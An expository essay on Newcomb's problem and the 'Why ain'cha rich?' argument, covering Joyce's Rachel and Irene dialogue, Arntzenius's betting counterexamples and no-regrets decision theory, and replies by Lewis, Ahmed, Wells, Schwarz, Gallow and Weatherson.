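# Rachel and Irene, the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, and Arntzenius's no-regrets decision theory

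## Who Rachel and Irene are, and how Joyce defends Rachel

Rachel and Irene are two imaginary people in James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999, pages 151 to 154), a book on decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose. Both face a Newcomb problem, in which a reliable predictor has already placed a large prize only if he predicted that the chooser would forgo a small sure one. Rachel takes the small sum and stays poor, while Irene leaves it and becomes rich. Rachel follows causal decision theory (CDT), the view that you should choose the act whose expected effects are best. Critics of CDT taunt people in her position by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Joyce wrote the exchange between Rachel and Irene to show that Rachel has an answer.

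In *No Regrets*, Frank Arntzenius (2007) dismisses the same "Why ain'cha rich?" objection without using Rachel and Irene. His agents are Mary, Harry and Johnny, and his main reply is a betting example in which followers of the rival theory foreseeably lose money.

### The psychologist's offer

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if he expected you to one-box.

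Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, which Greene (2018) quotes in *Success-First Decision Theories*, has no boxes. A brilliant and very rich psychologist knows you well enough to predict your choices with high accuracy. He stops you one Monday on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. He tells you that last Friday he predicted whether you would take it. If he predicted that you would refuse, he deposited $1,000,000 in your account that day; if he predicted that you would accept, he deposited nothing. Refusing corresponds to one-boxing and accepting to two-boxing.

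| | $1,000,000 in the account | Nothing in the account |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the bill | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take the bill | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Joyce adapted the story from one that Howard Sobel published in 1985. Sobel thought that the boxes in Newcomb's problem lead to confusions that make one-boxing look better than it is. In the bank account version, it is hard to imagine that refusing a banknote on Monday affects the previous Friday's deposit.

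A Newcomb problem does not need a predictor. On Joyce's general account, such a problem arises whenever one act is a sign of something good and another is a sign of something bad, neither act helps to bring about what it indicates, and the second has a small benefit of its own. He calls the first act "auspicious" and the second "efficacious". His book opens with a spoof example in which a "patsy gene" causes both an interest in decision theory and a lifetime of foolish choices, and research has shown that everyone who reads as far as page 3 carries it. Stopping on page 2 would be good news about your genes but would not change them, and you would miss the fun of hunting for the book's fallacies.

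### Two ways to value an act

CDT's main rival is evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that you should choose the act that gives the best expected outcome on the supposition that you perform it, whether or not the act causes that outcome. Joyce calls its formula Jeffrey's Equation, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

V(A) = Σ Cr(S | A) × u(A, S)

A is an act, and the sum runs over states S, which are ways the world might be, exactly one of which obtains. The term u(A, S) is the utility of doing A when S obtains. Cr(S | A) is your credence in S, or degree of belief from 0 to 1, given that you do A. V measures how good the news that you had done A would be.

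For CDT, Joyce uses what he calls Stalnaker's Equation, after Robert Stalnaker. It has the same shape, but a causal probability, Cr(S \ A), takes the place of the ordinary conditional one. It stands for how far you believe that doing A would promote S:

U(A) = Σ Cr(S \ A) × u(A, S)

David Lewis put the causation into the states instead. List the causal situations K you might be in, each of which fixes how the things you care about depend on your acts, and weight them by your plain credences:

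U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × u(A, K)

Arntzenius uses this form and defines an act's causal utility as the average of its values in each causal situation, weighted by your credence in those situations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the different formulations make equivalent recommendations whenever their background assumptions hold, and they give the same recommendation in the psychologist case.

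Suppose now that he is right 90% of the time, whichever way you choose, and that you value money in proportion to its amount. By Jeffrey's Equation,

V(refuse) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(take) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

An evidentialist therefore refuses. By her calculation, refusing has the higher expected value if her credence in getting the million, given that she refuses, exceeds her credence in getting it, given that she takes the thousand, by more than 0.001. A psychologist who is right only 50.1% of the time is accurate enough to meet this condition.

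For the causal calculation, let p be your credence that the million is in the account. Nothing you do on Monday can change what happened on Friday, so p stays the same for both acts:

U(refuse) = 1,000,000p

U(take) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking the bill is better by exactly 1,000 whatever p is, so the psychologist's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison. In the table, the lower row is likewise better than the upper row in each column, which decision theorists call dominance. Dominance reasoning is sound only if the states are independent of the acts, and Greene points out that the two camps disagree about what kind of independence is needed. Causalists require only causal independence, which the deposit has. Evidentialists also require that your act be no evidence about the state, but in a Newcomb problem it is strong evidence.

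### The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument

Let a thousand people like Irene and a thousand like Rachel meet the psychologist. The Irenes will average about $900,000 each and the Rachels about $101,000. The argument against CDT then goes as follows:

1. In Newcomb problems, people who forgo the small sum end up richer on average than people who take it.
2. Everyone can foresee this before choosing, the takers included.
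3. Money, or the utility it stands for, is all that anyone in the problem is after.
4. So followers of CDT choose in a way that they can foresee will leave them worse off by the only measure they care about, and CDT cannot be the right account of rational choice.

It matters whether the wealth was foreseeable. A lottery winner is rich too, but nobody infers that buying the ticket was wise, because nobody could have foreseen the win. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, therefore rest the challenge on the fact that people may know in advance that acts conforming to EDT have the better return.

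The last step is the doubtful one. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, shows how easily one can support it with a premise that begs the question. If the premise is that a choice is rational exactly when it maximizes expected return, and "expected return" means the averages just given, then the premise restates EDT, because those averages are the evidential values V. Wells prefers to treat the argument as an inference to the best explanation: the Irenes do better than the Rachels, and the best explanation is that the Irenes choose rationally and the Rachels do not. Rachel can contest this inference without presupposing her own theory, but she needs a better explanation of why she is poor.

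### Rachel's answer

Joyce answers for Rachel in a passage that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reprints in Read the Sequences' *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. Rachel says that she is not rich because she is not the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse. She knows this about herself and knows that he knows it, so it was reasonable for her to think that the million was not in her account, that $1,000 was the most she would get whatever she did, and that she should take it. Irene had a million waiting for her, but Rachel's options never included one.

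Rachel says slightly more here than she needs to. Her low credence that the million was in the account explains why she isn't surprised that she didn't get rich, but it doesn't justify taking the bill. She would also have taken the bill if she had been sure the million was there, and would have left with $1,001,000.

Irene then asks whether Rachel doesn't wish she were like her, the refusing type. This looks like a trap. If Rachel says no, she seems to be turning up her nose at a million dollars. If she says yes, she seems to admit that taking the money was a mistake. Joyce thinks that she can and should say yes: it would have been better for her to be the refusing type. When Irene pounces on the admission, Rachel explains that it doesn't get Irene where she wants to go. One can wish to be a refuser in a Newcomb problem and still think, quite consistently, that one should take the $1,000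 whatever type one is. Rachel is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice." (Yudkowsky reads the same lines as proof that she envies Irene nothing but the choice.)

Timing helps to separate Rachel's wish from her choice. Suppose that on Thursday, before the psychologist made his prediction, Rachel could have trained herself to refuse such offers. The training would have caused him to deposit the million, so a causal decision theorist would have recommended it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this position, on which cultivating the disposition beforehand is rational even though the act it leads to is not. By Monday, Rachel can no longer affect the deposit. If the account is empty, refusing as Irene does would get her $0.

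Wells offers a case in which this kind of answer is hard to resist. An observer looks at people's eyes and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judges that they are blue. Every month Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box, and Green, who does not, takes both. Blue gets far richer, even though Blue forgoes $1,000 a month and Green does as well as Green possibly could. The predictor in Newcomb's problem could similarly work from a brain scan, looking for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Wells holds that the wealth gap would then have the same explanation, which is that people with the property get the chance of a million and people without it seldom do.

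Riches can still be evidence of rationality. In another of Wells's cases, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, and you can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Watson takes it for free and gains $1,000 a month on average, while Dudley pays and loses $2,000. Both had the same opportunities, so Dudley's poverty counts against his choices.

An evidentialist can accept everything about the eyes and still side with Irene. Green knows the color of his own eyes, so leaving $1,000 behind would tell him nothing new about the box, and by Jeffrey's Equation too he should take both. Wells grants this. The eye-color case therefore shows that wealth can be a poor guide to rationality, but an evidentialist will deny that it is one when the act itself is evidence about the prize. Joyce's Rachel, however, claims to know her type already. If she is certain of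 it, and the psychologist responds only to her type, then her act gives her no new evidence either, and by EDT too she should take the bill. Ellery Eells defended EDT similarly in the early 1980s, arguing that an agent who reflects on her own beliefs and desires will find that they screen off the evidence in her act. The dispute is sharpest when the chooser is not yet sure of her type.

### Who rewards what

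Rachel's reply goes back to a remark that Allan Gibbard and William Harper made in 1978. They wrote that the moral of Newcomb's problem is that if someone predicts behavior very well and rewards predicted irrationality richly, "then irrationality will be richly rewarded." Lewis quotes them with approval in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He argues that two-boxers never had any choice about whether to have a million, because there were no millions to be had when they chose. The riches were "reserved for the irrational." He suggests saying "pre-rewarded" to avoid implying that the irrational act causes the reward.

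Lewis then asks whether one-boxers should accept this moral too, so that everyone could agree that a good enough predictor can arrange for the smart to be poor, whatever the correct theory of rationality turns out to be. He concludes, with regret, that they could not all agree, and he gives a short proof. Translated to Joyce's story, the proof begins with a change in the psychologist's rule. He now deposits the million if and only if he predicts that you will do whatever EDT condemns, and you know this.

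The psychologist cannot carry out his new policy, because every case leads to a contradiction. Suppose refusing is irrational according to EDT. Then refusing is a nearly certain sign of the million and taking is a nearly certain sign of an empty account, so refusing has a much higher V and is not irrational according to EDT after all. The same reasoning applies, with the acts exchanged, if taking is irrational according to EDT. If the two acts tie, neither is irrational according to EDT, so the psychologist never deposits anything. Taking the bill is then better by $1,000, so the acts do not tie.

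The reason is that, for an evidentialist, expecting riches to accompany one act and no other is sufficient reason to perform it. So nobody can richly reward in advance what an evidentialist considers irrational, except by surprise, and two-boxers knew what to expect. Lewis calls the result a standoff. He thinks the one-boxers' millions prove nothing and they disagree, but both positions are consistent. Rachel has therefore shown that a causal decision theorist can be poor without being surprised or repentant, but she has given Irene no reason that Irene would recognize to think that refusing the $1,000 was a mistake.

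### Gallow: the wealth that a choice creates

Rachel never has to say what comparison would be fair if it is unfair to compare her bank balance with Irene's. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow puts that question to Chloe, a two-boxer who has just left a game show with $1,000, while Erica, a one-boxer, left with $1,000,000. Like Rachel, Chloe starts by complaining that the other player had more money in front of her. She could stop there and deny any connection between rational choice and the goods one expects to end up with, but that seems drastic to her, so she looks for a connection.

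She first proposes judging each choice within its own long run, meaning the series of repetitions you would expect to face if you always chose that way. A choice is irrational if the alternative would have earned more in that same series. By this test, one-boxing is irrational and two-boxing is not. But the test makes both choices irrational in a game with two doors, where $100 lies behind whichever door the predictor thinks you will not open and he is right 80% of the time. Whichever door you choose, you expect $20 from it and $80 from the other.

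Chloe next compares strategies, which assign a probability to each act, and looks for one that further deliberation would give her no reason to change. Arntzenius defends a theory of this sort. Erica answers with an example involving two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected you to take Y and nothing otherwise, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Chloe's stable strategy is to take X with probability 7/8, which earns her $11.25 on average. Erica takes Y every time and collects $20, so Chloe has to admit that she could have done better.

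So she gives up on equalizing opportunities and asks how much each player squanders. For a choice between two acts, the loss from choosing A is

Loss(A) = (expected return of the alternative, given that you choose A) − (expected return of A, given that you choose A)

and a choice is irrational if the alternative has a smaller loss. In the 90% Newcomb problem, a two-boxer expects $101,000 and would have expected $100,000 from one-boxing in the same circumstances, a loss of −$1,000, or in other words a gain. A one-boxer expects $900,000 and would have expected $901,000 from two-boxing, a loss of $1,000. The two doors no longer cause trouble, since each squanders $60 and you may open either. What speaks for a choice, on this theory, is the wealth that it creates and not the wealth that the chooser ends up with. An heir with a large fortune need not be a shrewd investor.

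Erica objects that her fortune rose by $1,000,000 on the show and Chloe's by only $1,000. Chloe replies with a game very close to Joyce's, in which the predictor pays the million into the player's bank account the day before. The one-boxer in that game is already a millionaire when she chooses, so leaving the thousand adds nothing to her fortune. The two games pose the same choice, so Chloe measures earnings against what the player would have had by choosing otherwise, not against what she had before. Erica remains unconvinced, and Lewis's standoff is now about who earned what. Leaving the thousand is evidence that the million is there, and she thinks that is enough for her to take credit for it.

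The new theory has drawbacks for a causalist. In the envelope game X squanders $10 and Y squanders $70, so Chloe must take X, although she expects $10 from it and Erica gets $20 from Y. Erica can ask her old question again, and Chloe has to answer that being rational sometimes makes people poorer. Chloe has also abandoned orthodox CDT. Lewis's formula weights causal situations by your current credences, so the better envelope depends on what you expect yourself to do. It is X if you are less than seven-eighths confident of taking X, and Y if you are more confident than that. Chloe's verdict doesn't depend on this expectation, because she calculates each loss from credences conditional on the act, as in Jeffrey's Equation. A causalist who wants Gallow's link between riches and rationality can therefore still endorse Rachel's choice on Monday, but has to reject the rule Rachel used to make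 it.

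## Arntzenius's counterexamples and the evidentialists' reply

Joyce, Lewis and Gallow all try to explain why causal decision theorists end up poor in Newcomb problems. Arntzenius defends CDT differently in section 7 of his paper. He accepts that followers of EDT will foreseeably be richer on average in these problems, but he describes a series of bets in which followers of EDT will foreseeably be poorer. If foreseeable poverty were enough to refute CDT, it would refute EDT too.

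### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Mary is an evidentialist who bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. She is convinced that the Yankees will win 90% of them. Before each game she must choose one of two bets:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Without further information, evidentialists and causalists both bet on the Yankees. That bet is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.70 on average, while the Red Sox bet is worth 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.70.

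Arntzenius then adds a predictor who is never wrong about Mary's choices or about the games. Just before she bets, he tells her whether she will win her bet, but not which team will win. Suppose he says that she will win. Then a bet on the Yankees would be a winning bet on the Yankees, which pays $1, and a bet on the Red Sox would be a winning bet on the Red Sox, which pays $2. If he says that she will lose, the bets cost her $2 and $1. By Jeffrey's Equation:

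After "you will win": V(Yankees) = 1, V(Red Sox) = 2

After "you will lose": V(Yankees) = −2, V(Red Sox) = −1

The Red Sox bet is better by $1 after either announcement, so Mary always makes it. But the Yankees win nine games in ten, so in ten typical games she loses $1 nine times and wins $2 once, an average loss of $0.70 a game. If she had ignored the predictor and bet on the Yankees, she would have gained an average of $0.70 a game, but an evidentialist has to take his announcements into account.

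A causalist starts from the causal situations "the Yankees win" and "the Red Sox win". Her bet doesn't affect which team wins. The announcement doesn't favor either team by itself, so her credence in a Yankees win stays at 0.9, and the causal utilities are still 0.70 for the Yankees bet and −0.70 for the Red Sox bet. She bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents a game.

This result depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she used "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet" instead, the Red Sox bet would be better by $1 in both, and the causal formula would lead her to Mary's choice. Arntzenius rejects this division because its elements are correlated with the acts. Yankees bets win 90% of the time and Red Sox bets only 10%. He limits his rule against such divisions to normal circumstances, because in Newcomb problems the contents of the box are also correlated with the acts,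 and he wants causalists to divide the possibilities by those contents. A causalist has a simpler reason to reject the division: the bet she places helps cause her to win or lose.

### What the causalist must not know

In a footnote, Arntzenius assumes that the causalist doesn't know she is one and has no credences about which bet she will make. Wells shows why Arntzenius needs this assumption. If p is her credence that the Yankees will win, the causal utility of the Yankees bet is 3p − 2 and that of the Red Sox bet is 2 − 3p, so the Yankees bet is better only if p is above two-thirds.

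Now suppose she hears "you will lose". The Yankees will then win if and only if she bets on the Red Sox, so p must equal her credence that she will bet on the Red Sox. If she expects to bet on the Yankees, she must expect them to lose, and the Red Sox bet looks better. If she expects to bet on the Red Sox, the Yankees bet looks better. This is decision instability, where becoming sure of any choice makes another look better. Arntzenius designed his own theory to deal with it.

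Wells also lets the players pay a small fee before the series to silence the predictor. The evidentialist pays, since she expects to lose 70 cents a game otherwise. A causalist who understands her own theory can't count on betting on the Yankees every time, so she pays too and ends up no richer than the evidentialist. The causalist who makes 70 cents a game is therefore one who doesn't know how she makes decisions. Rachel doesn't need to be ignorant of this in Newcomb's problem, because taking the bill leaves her $1,000 better off whatever she expects herself to do.

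### Is the story coherent?

Ahmed and Price raise two objections to the example. One is that it is subtly incoherent, and for this they draw on the philosopher Michael Dummett. Dummett argued, roughly, that someone can coherently believe her act brings about an earlier event only if she cannot find out, independently of her decision, whether the event has happened. Otherwise she could wait until she learned that it had not happened and then perform the act, which would break the supposed connection. Dummett's work also bears on Newcomb's problem. In *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) point out that if refusing the $1,000 caused the earlier deposit, causalists would agree that one should refuse.

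There is a similar tension in Mary's beliefs. Once she hears that she will win her bet, she treats betting on the Red Sox as a certain sign that they will win. If she also thinks she can still bet either way, then as far as she can tell, the result will match whichever bet she makes, so she can't also think that the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning whatever she bets.

The events in the story could still happen. If Mary always bets on the Red Sox, the predictor can truthfully say "lose" before each game the Yankees will win and "win" before each of the others. Any incoherence must be in her beliefs about her options while she is choosing.

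Chris Leong makes the related point in *Oracle Predictions Don't Apply to Non-Existent Worlds* that an oracle's prediction has to be true only in the world that comes about. If the Yankees are going to win and you will bet on them after hearing "you will win", the oracle can truthfully say so. It doesn't follow that you would have won by betting on the Red Sox, because if you had been disposed to bet on them after hearing those words, the oracle would not have said them. If the Yankees are going to win, but you would bet on the Red Sox after "win" and on the Yankees after "lose", neither prediction would be true, so the oracle must keep quiet.

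Leong thinks this damages both theories, because if the announcement varies with the agent's choice, part of the past doesn't stay fixed. Causalists can instead hold both the announcement and the game fixed and say that if Mary had switched bets, the predictor would have been wrong. They already say this about the predictor in Newcomb's problem.

### The wrong average

Ahmed and Price's other objection is that the example averages returns over an inappropriate population of acts. Wells, who accepts that the example fails, explains that EDT never recommends Red Sox bets while Mary expects them to do worse. Before the announcement, she expects them to do worse, but EDT doesn't yet recommend them. After the announcement, EDT recommends them, but by then she expects them to do better.

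The averages hide this because the two kinds of bettor seldom hear the same announcement:

| | Hears "you will win" | Hears "you will lose" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets on the Yankees | 90% of games, +$1 | 10% of games, −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Always bets on the Red Sox | 10% of games, +$2 | 90% of games, −$1 | −$0.70 |

Among people who hear the same announcement, the Red Sox bettors always do $1 better than the Yankees bettors. They are poorer overall because they are usually told they will lose. Rachel defends herself against Irene in almost the same way, so an evidentialist who uses this defense for Mary has to explain why Rachel can't use it too. The obvious answer is that Mary knows what the predictor announced when she bets, whereas Rachel doesn't know what is in her account.

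### Visible contents

Arntzenius's second case doesn't require the agents to be ignorant of their own theory. It is a Newcomb problem with $1 in one box and either $10 or nothing in the other, and you see what is in both boxes before you choose. Evidentialists and causalists agree that you should take both, since your choice tells you nothing new about the contents. The predictor foresees this, so evidentialists and causalists always find the second box empty and leave with $1. Some people, whom Arntzenius calls insane, take only the second box even when they can see $10 in it and $1 in the other. They foreseeably leave with $10.

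He thinks that nobody would conclude from this that the insane people are the most rational. Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) reject the label "insane". On their view, you should choose the output of your decision procedure that would have the best results, counting predictions of that output as depending on it. An evidentialist can't give the same reply, because you should take both boxes according to EDT too. She needs a reason why foreseeable wealth counts when the second box is closed but not when it is open.

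Arif Ahmed offers one in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2021) reports it in a blog post titled *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, as Lewis's paper is. For Ahmed, an outcome is foreseeable in the relevant sense only if the agent can foresee it from the evidence she has when she chooses. If you can see that the box is empty, then being rich is not a foreseeable outcome of anything you might do. The same restriction protects Mary, who already knows whether she will win.

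### Who faces the same choice?

Schwarz objects that Ahmed has now built EDT into the test. The test judges a choice by the return you would expect from it, given your evidence and the supposition that you make it, which is how EDT judges choices. The original argument seemed to require only the observation that one-boxers end up rich, without assuming any decision theory.

Schwarz thinks that such observations are worthless unless the people in them face the same choice. Suppose a host lets supporters of CDT order from a five-star menu and offers supporters of EDT rotten rat meat or stale bread. The first group will eat better, but this has nothing to do with how well they choose. In Newcomb's problem, each side has its own view of what makes two choices the same. Ahmed groups people by the information they have when they choose. Schwarz groups them by the relevant facts outside their control,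 such as what is in the box. Supporters of FDT group them by the general set-up, even if one person sees a full box and another an empty one. Each way of grouping picks out different winners:

| People face the same choice if they share | Newcomb's problem | Yankees and Red Sox | Visible contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their information (Ahmed) | One-boxers | Red Sox bettors | Two-boxers |
| The facts outside their control (Schwarz) | Two-boxers | Yankees bettors, in the 90% of games the Yankees win | Two-boxers |
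| The general set-up (FDT) | One-boxers | Yankees bettors | One-boxers |

Ahmed complains that nobody can justify the causalist's grouping without begging the question. Schwarz agrees but thinks the same is true of the other two groupings, and concludes that "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments always beg the question. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, blames the lack of consensus after fifty-seven years on a failure to describe Newcomb's problem concretely. If Schwarz is right, more detail won't settle what the winnings show, because people can agree on every detail of a case and still group the players differently.

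### Paying not to know

Later critics of EDT have looked for cases in which the evidentialist can't object to the grouping. Some start from a variant of Newcomb's problem in which you can either look inside the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. An evidentialist knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, so the opaque box will probably be empty. If she doesn't look, she will take only the opaque box and probably find the million. Wells calculates that with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, she would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking, which is the difference between the evidential values of one-boxing and two-boxing. But she can still end up richer than a causalist who looks and takes both boxes, so causalists can't use the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against her in this case.

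It also isn't clear that she pays for nothing. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, note that paying the fee stops her from later making a choice she already regards as a mistake. In their own case, paying has no such benefit. Captors toss a coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds a light flashes, and it is red with 90% probability after tails and 10% after heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later flash red too, and then he forgets the round. He knows that he always makes the same decision. If he sees red and doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he does pay, he may be looking at a flash he rigged, so the red light is weaker evidence and his confidence drops a little. An evidentialist who dreads torture enough will therefore pay, although the payment can't affect the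 coin. Under both CDT and FDT, he should keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that the calculation fails on one disputed view of how to update your beliefs when you don't know which round you are in.

### A fair coin

Wells wants a case in which evidentialists end up poorer even though they have had the same opportunities. He returns to his coin-toss box, which holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice and can be taken for free or bought for $3,000. He adds a light and a predictor who has predicted whether you will buy. The predictor turns the light on if the box holds the check and he expects you to take it for free, and off if the box holds the invoice and he expects you to buy. Otherwise he tosses another coin to set the light. You may look at the light before you choose, or pay $2,000 not to look.

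Assume that the predictor is never wrong and that the light is on. If an evidentialist buys, the predictor expected her to, and the light can then be on only if the box holds the check. She therefore values buying at $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the chance of the check is two-thirds, so she values taking it at about $2,667. If the light is off, she values buying at about −$3,667 and taking the box for free at −$4,000. So an evidentialist who looks will buy whether the light is on or off, and she can foresee losing $2,000 on average. She instead pays the $2,000 fee not to look, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average, including the fee. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average.

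The evidentialist would do equally well if she could bind herself in advance to look and then not buy. Wells answers that the causalist can't bind herself either, so this inability can't explain why only the evidentialist loses money. His example also has one advantage over Arntzenius's. Taking the box for free is better by $3,000 whatever it contains, so the causalist can know her own theory and still do what it recommends.

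Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). As Weatherson summarizes the reply in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), the two players are not in equivalent situations at the first stage because one expects to follow EDT later and the other CDT, which gives them different evidence about what will happen. Weatherson thinks this proves too much, because in Newcomb's problem the causalist expects an empty box and the evidentialist expects a full one, so by the same standard nobody could compare their winnings there either. Joyce's Rachel, who is sure of her type, does expect an empty box, but an evidentialist could reply that a player who hasn't made up her mind need not have either expectation.

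### Weatherson's coin game

Weatherson then offers a game that avoids Ahmed's complaint. A fair coin lands, and you see the result but a demon does not. You say "Up" or "Down", and the demon, who hears you, guesses how the coin landed. He wants to guess correctly, and before the game he predicted, almost without error, what you would say after heads and what you would say after tails. If your answer tells him nothing, or surprises him, he guesses at random. Your payoffs, in units of utility, are:

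| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, you say Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, you say Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, you say Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, you say Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads everybody says Up, and the demon knows it. Suppose the coin lands tails. If the demon expected you to say Up after tails as well, he guesses at random, so Up is worth 34 on average and Down is worth 22. If he expected Down, he takes Up as a sign of heads and Down as a sign of tails, so Up is worth 40 and Down is worth 44.

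An evidentialist assumes that the demon has predicted her correctly, compares 34 with 44, and says Down. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. On Gallow's theory, you choose the option with the lower loss. Up has a loss of 22 − 34 = −12 and Down a loss of 40 − 44 = −4, so you say Up. The demon then learns nothing from your answer and always guesses at random, and you average 220 after heads and 34 after tails, or 127 overall. But Weatherson lists Arntzenius's theory among the causal theories that agree with EDT about this choice.

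The players have the same beliefs when the coin lands tails, so the evidentialist can't say that her opponent had different evidence. But she can reply that among players who see tails, she gets 44 and Gallow's follower gets 34. She is poorer overall only because of the games where the coin lands heads. In those games both players say Up, but the demon sees through only her. If she groups players by their information, as Ahmed does, she has never made the worse choice.

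Weatherson does not claim that his game refutes EDT. If the 400 prize were reduced to less than 60, evidentialists would average more than followers of Gallow's theory. But the size of that prize doesn't affect what either player should say after tails, which is the only point at which they disagree. He concludes that average winnings show which theory would have been best to adopt before the game. Since evidentialists evaluate each choice when they come to it, he argues, they can't consistently appeal to average winnings.

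## Arntzenius's theory of choice without foreseeable regret

Arntzenius's main argument against EDT rests on a maxim about regret, not on average winnings. He names the maxim after Edith Piaf, who sang "Non, je ne regrette rien" ("No, I regret nothing"). Piaf's maxim is that a rational person should never be able to foresee that they will regret their decision. Arntzenius argues that EDT and standard CDT violate it in different ways, and he proposes a version of CDT meant to satisfy it.

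### Desire Reflection

Arntzenius models his principle on Bas van Fraassen's Belief Reflection, which requires your credence in a claim now to equal the credence you expect to have in it later. Desire Reflection replaces credence with desirability, or how much you want something all things considered:

Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X))

Des₁(X) is how desirable X is to you now, and Des₂(X) is how desirable it will be to you at a later time. E₁ is your present expectation, the average of the possible later values, weighted by your credence in each.

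The principle allows your tastes to change. You may like bananas better today and know that you will like oranges better tomorrow. But it rules out wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch if you know that tomorrow morning you will want an orange for that same lunch.

People who violate Desire Reflection may lose money. Suppose a stand outside your door is due to give you orange juice in two days. Today you would pay 10 cents to change the order to coffee, and tomorrow you would pay 10 cents to change it back. The merchant could collect 20 cents and still give you orange juice. Arntzenius admits that you could see this coming and refuse the first trade, but he finds such foreseeable switches deeply worrying.

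His argument needs only Weak Desire Reflection, which forbids violations that result merely from updating on evidence. He supports it by imagining a friend who shares your initial credences and your utilities and then learns something more. The friend isn't allowed to tell you what he has learned, but he can advise you what to do, and surely you should take his advice. Your better-informed future self is like this friend, so you should already value your options as you expect to value them then.

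### Looking in the boxes

To show that EDT violates the weak principle, Arntzenius returns to the Newcomb problem with $1 in one box and either $10 or nothing in the other. This time Mary can't see the contents when she chooses, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. By Jeffrey's Equation:

V(one box) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

V(both boxes) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2

Mary types her choice into a computer, and an hour later the game master reads it and pays her. In between, she sees what is in the boxes. By then she is not completely sure what she typed, so she can still compare the values of the two choices:

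| | Before looking | After seeing no $10 | After seeing the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Both boxes | 2 | 1 | 11 |

Before she looks, she prefers one box, but she knows that she will prefer both whatever she sees. If p is her present credence that the $10 is there, she expects the values she will later assign to average 10p for one box and 10p + 1 for both. For these averages to equal her present values of 9 and 2, p would have to be both 0.9 and 0.1.

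The trouble comes from the conditional credences in Jeffrey's Equation. Belief Reflection constrains only unconditional credences, so your expected future credence in the $10 conditional on taking both boxes can differ from your present conditional credence. A causalist uses only p, her unconditional credence in the $10. Before she looks, her causal utilities are 10p for one box and 10p + 1 for both, and she expects them to average the same after she looks. Arntzenius shows that CDT satisfies the weak principle whenever the causal situations are detailed enough that each one, together with an act, fixes the outcome. If the world is indeterministic, they need only fix the outcome's chances, as long as the new information concerns only events before the act.

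One might object that it makes no sense to assign expected utilities to a choice Mary has already typed in. Arntzenius replies that she still has the credences and utilities needed to calculate them, and that there are similar examples with future acts.

An evidentialist has a better reply: the friend's advice would tell Mary nothing about the money, because a friend who had looked in the boxes would tell her to take both whatever he saw. She could agree that this is the right advice given what he knows, and still say that her choice is evidence about the contents for her, though no longer for him. An evidentialist foresees that she too would want both boxes if she looked, which is why she will pay not to look. Weak Desire Reflection counts this foreseen change of mind as a fault, but she has little reason to accept the principle unless she already doubts that such evidence should guide her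 choice.

### Psycho Johnny

Arntzenius uses a case by the philosopher Andy Egan to argue that standard CDT violates Piaf's maxim too. Johnny has a button that will kill all psychopaths. Pushing it is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath himself and −100 if he is, and not pushing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, but it is 0.9 on the supposition that he pushes and 0 on the supposition that he doesn't.

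At first the causal utility of pushing is

0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9

so Johnny decides to push. Before he moves, he becomes sure that he will, and his credence that he is a psychopath rises to 0.9. The causal utility of pushing is now

0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89

(Arntzenius's paper prints −80.) Not pushing is still worth 0, so Johnny regrets his decision before he has carried it out. If he decides not to push, he becomes sure that he is not a psychopath, so pushing is worth 10 and he regrets that decision instead.

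Newcomb's problem doesn't have this instability, since a causalist prefers taking both boxes whatever she expects to do. Egan thinks pushing is plainly irrational and treats the case as a counterexample to CDT. Arntzenius has no strong intuition about pushing. He objects to the fact that Johnny can foresee regretting whatever he decides.

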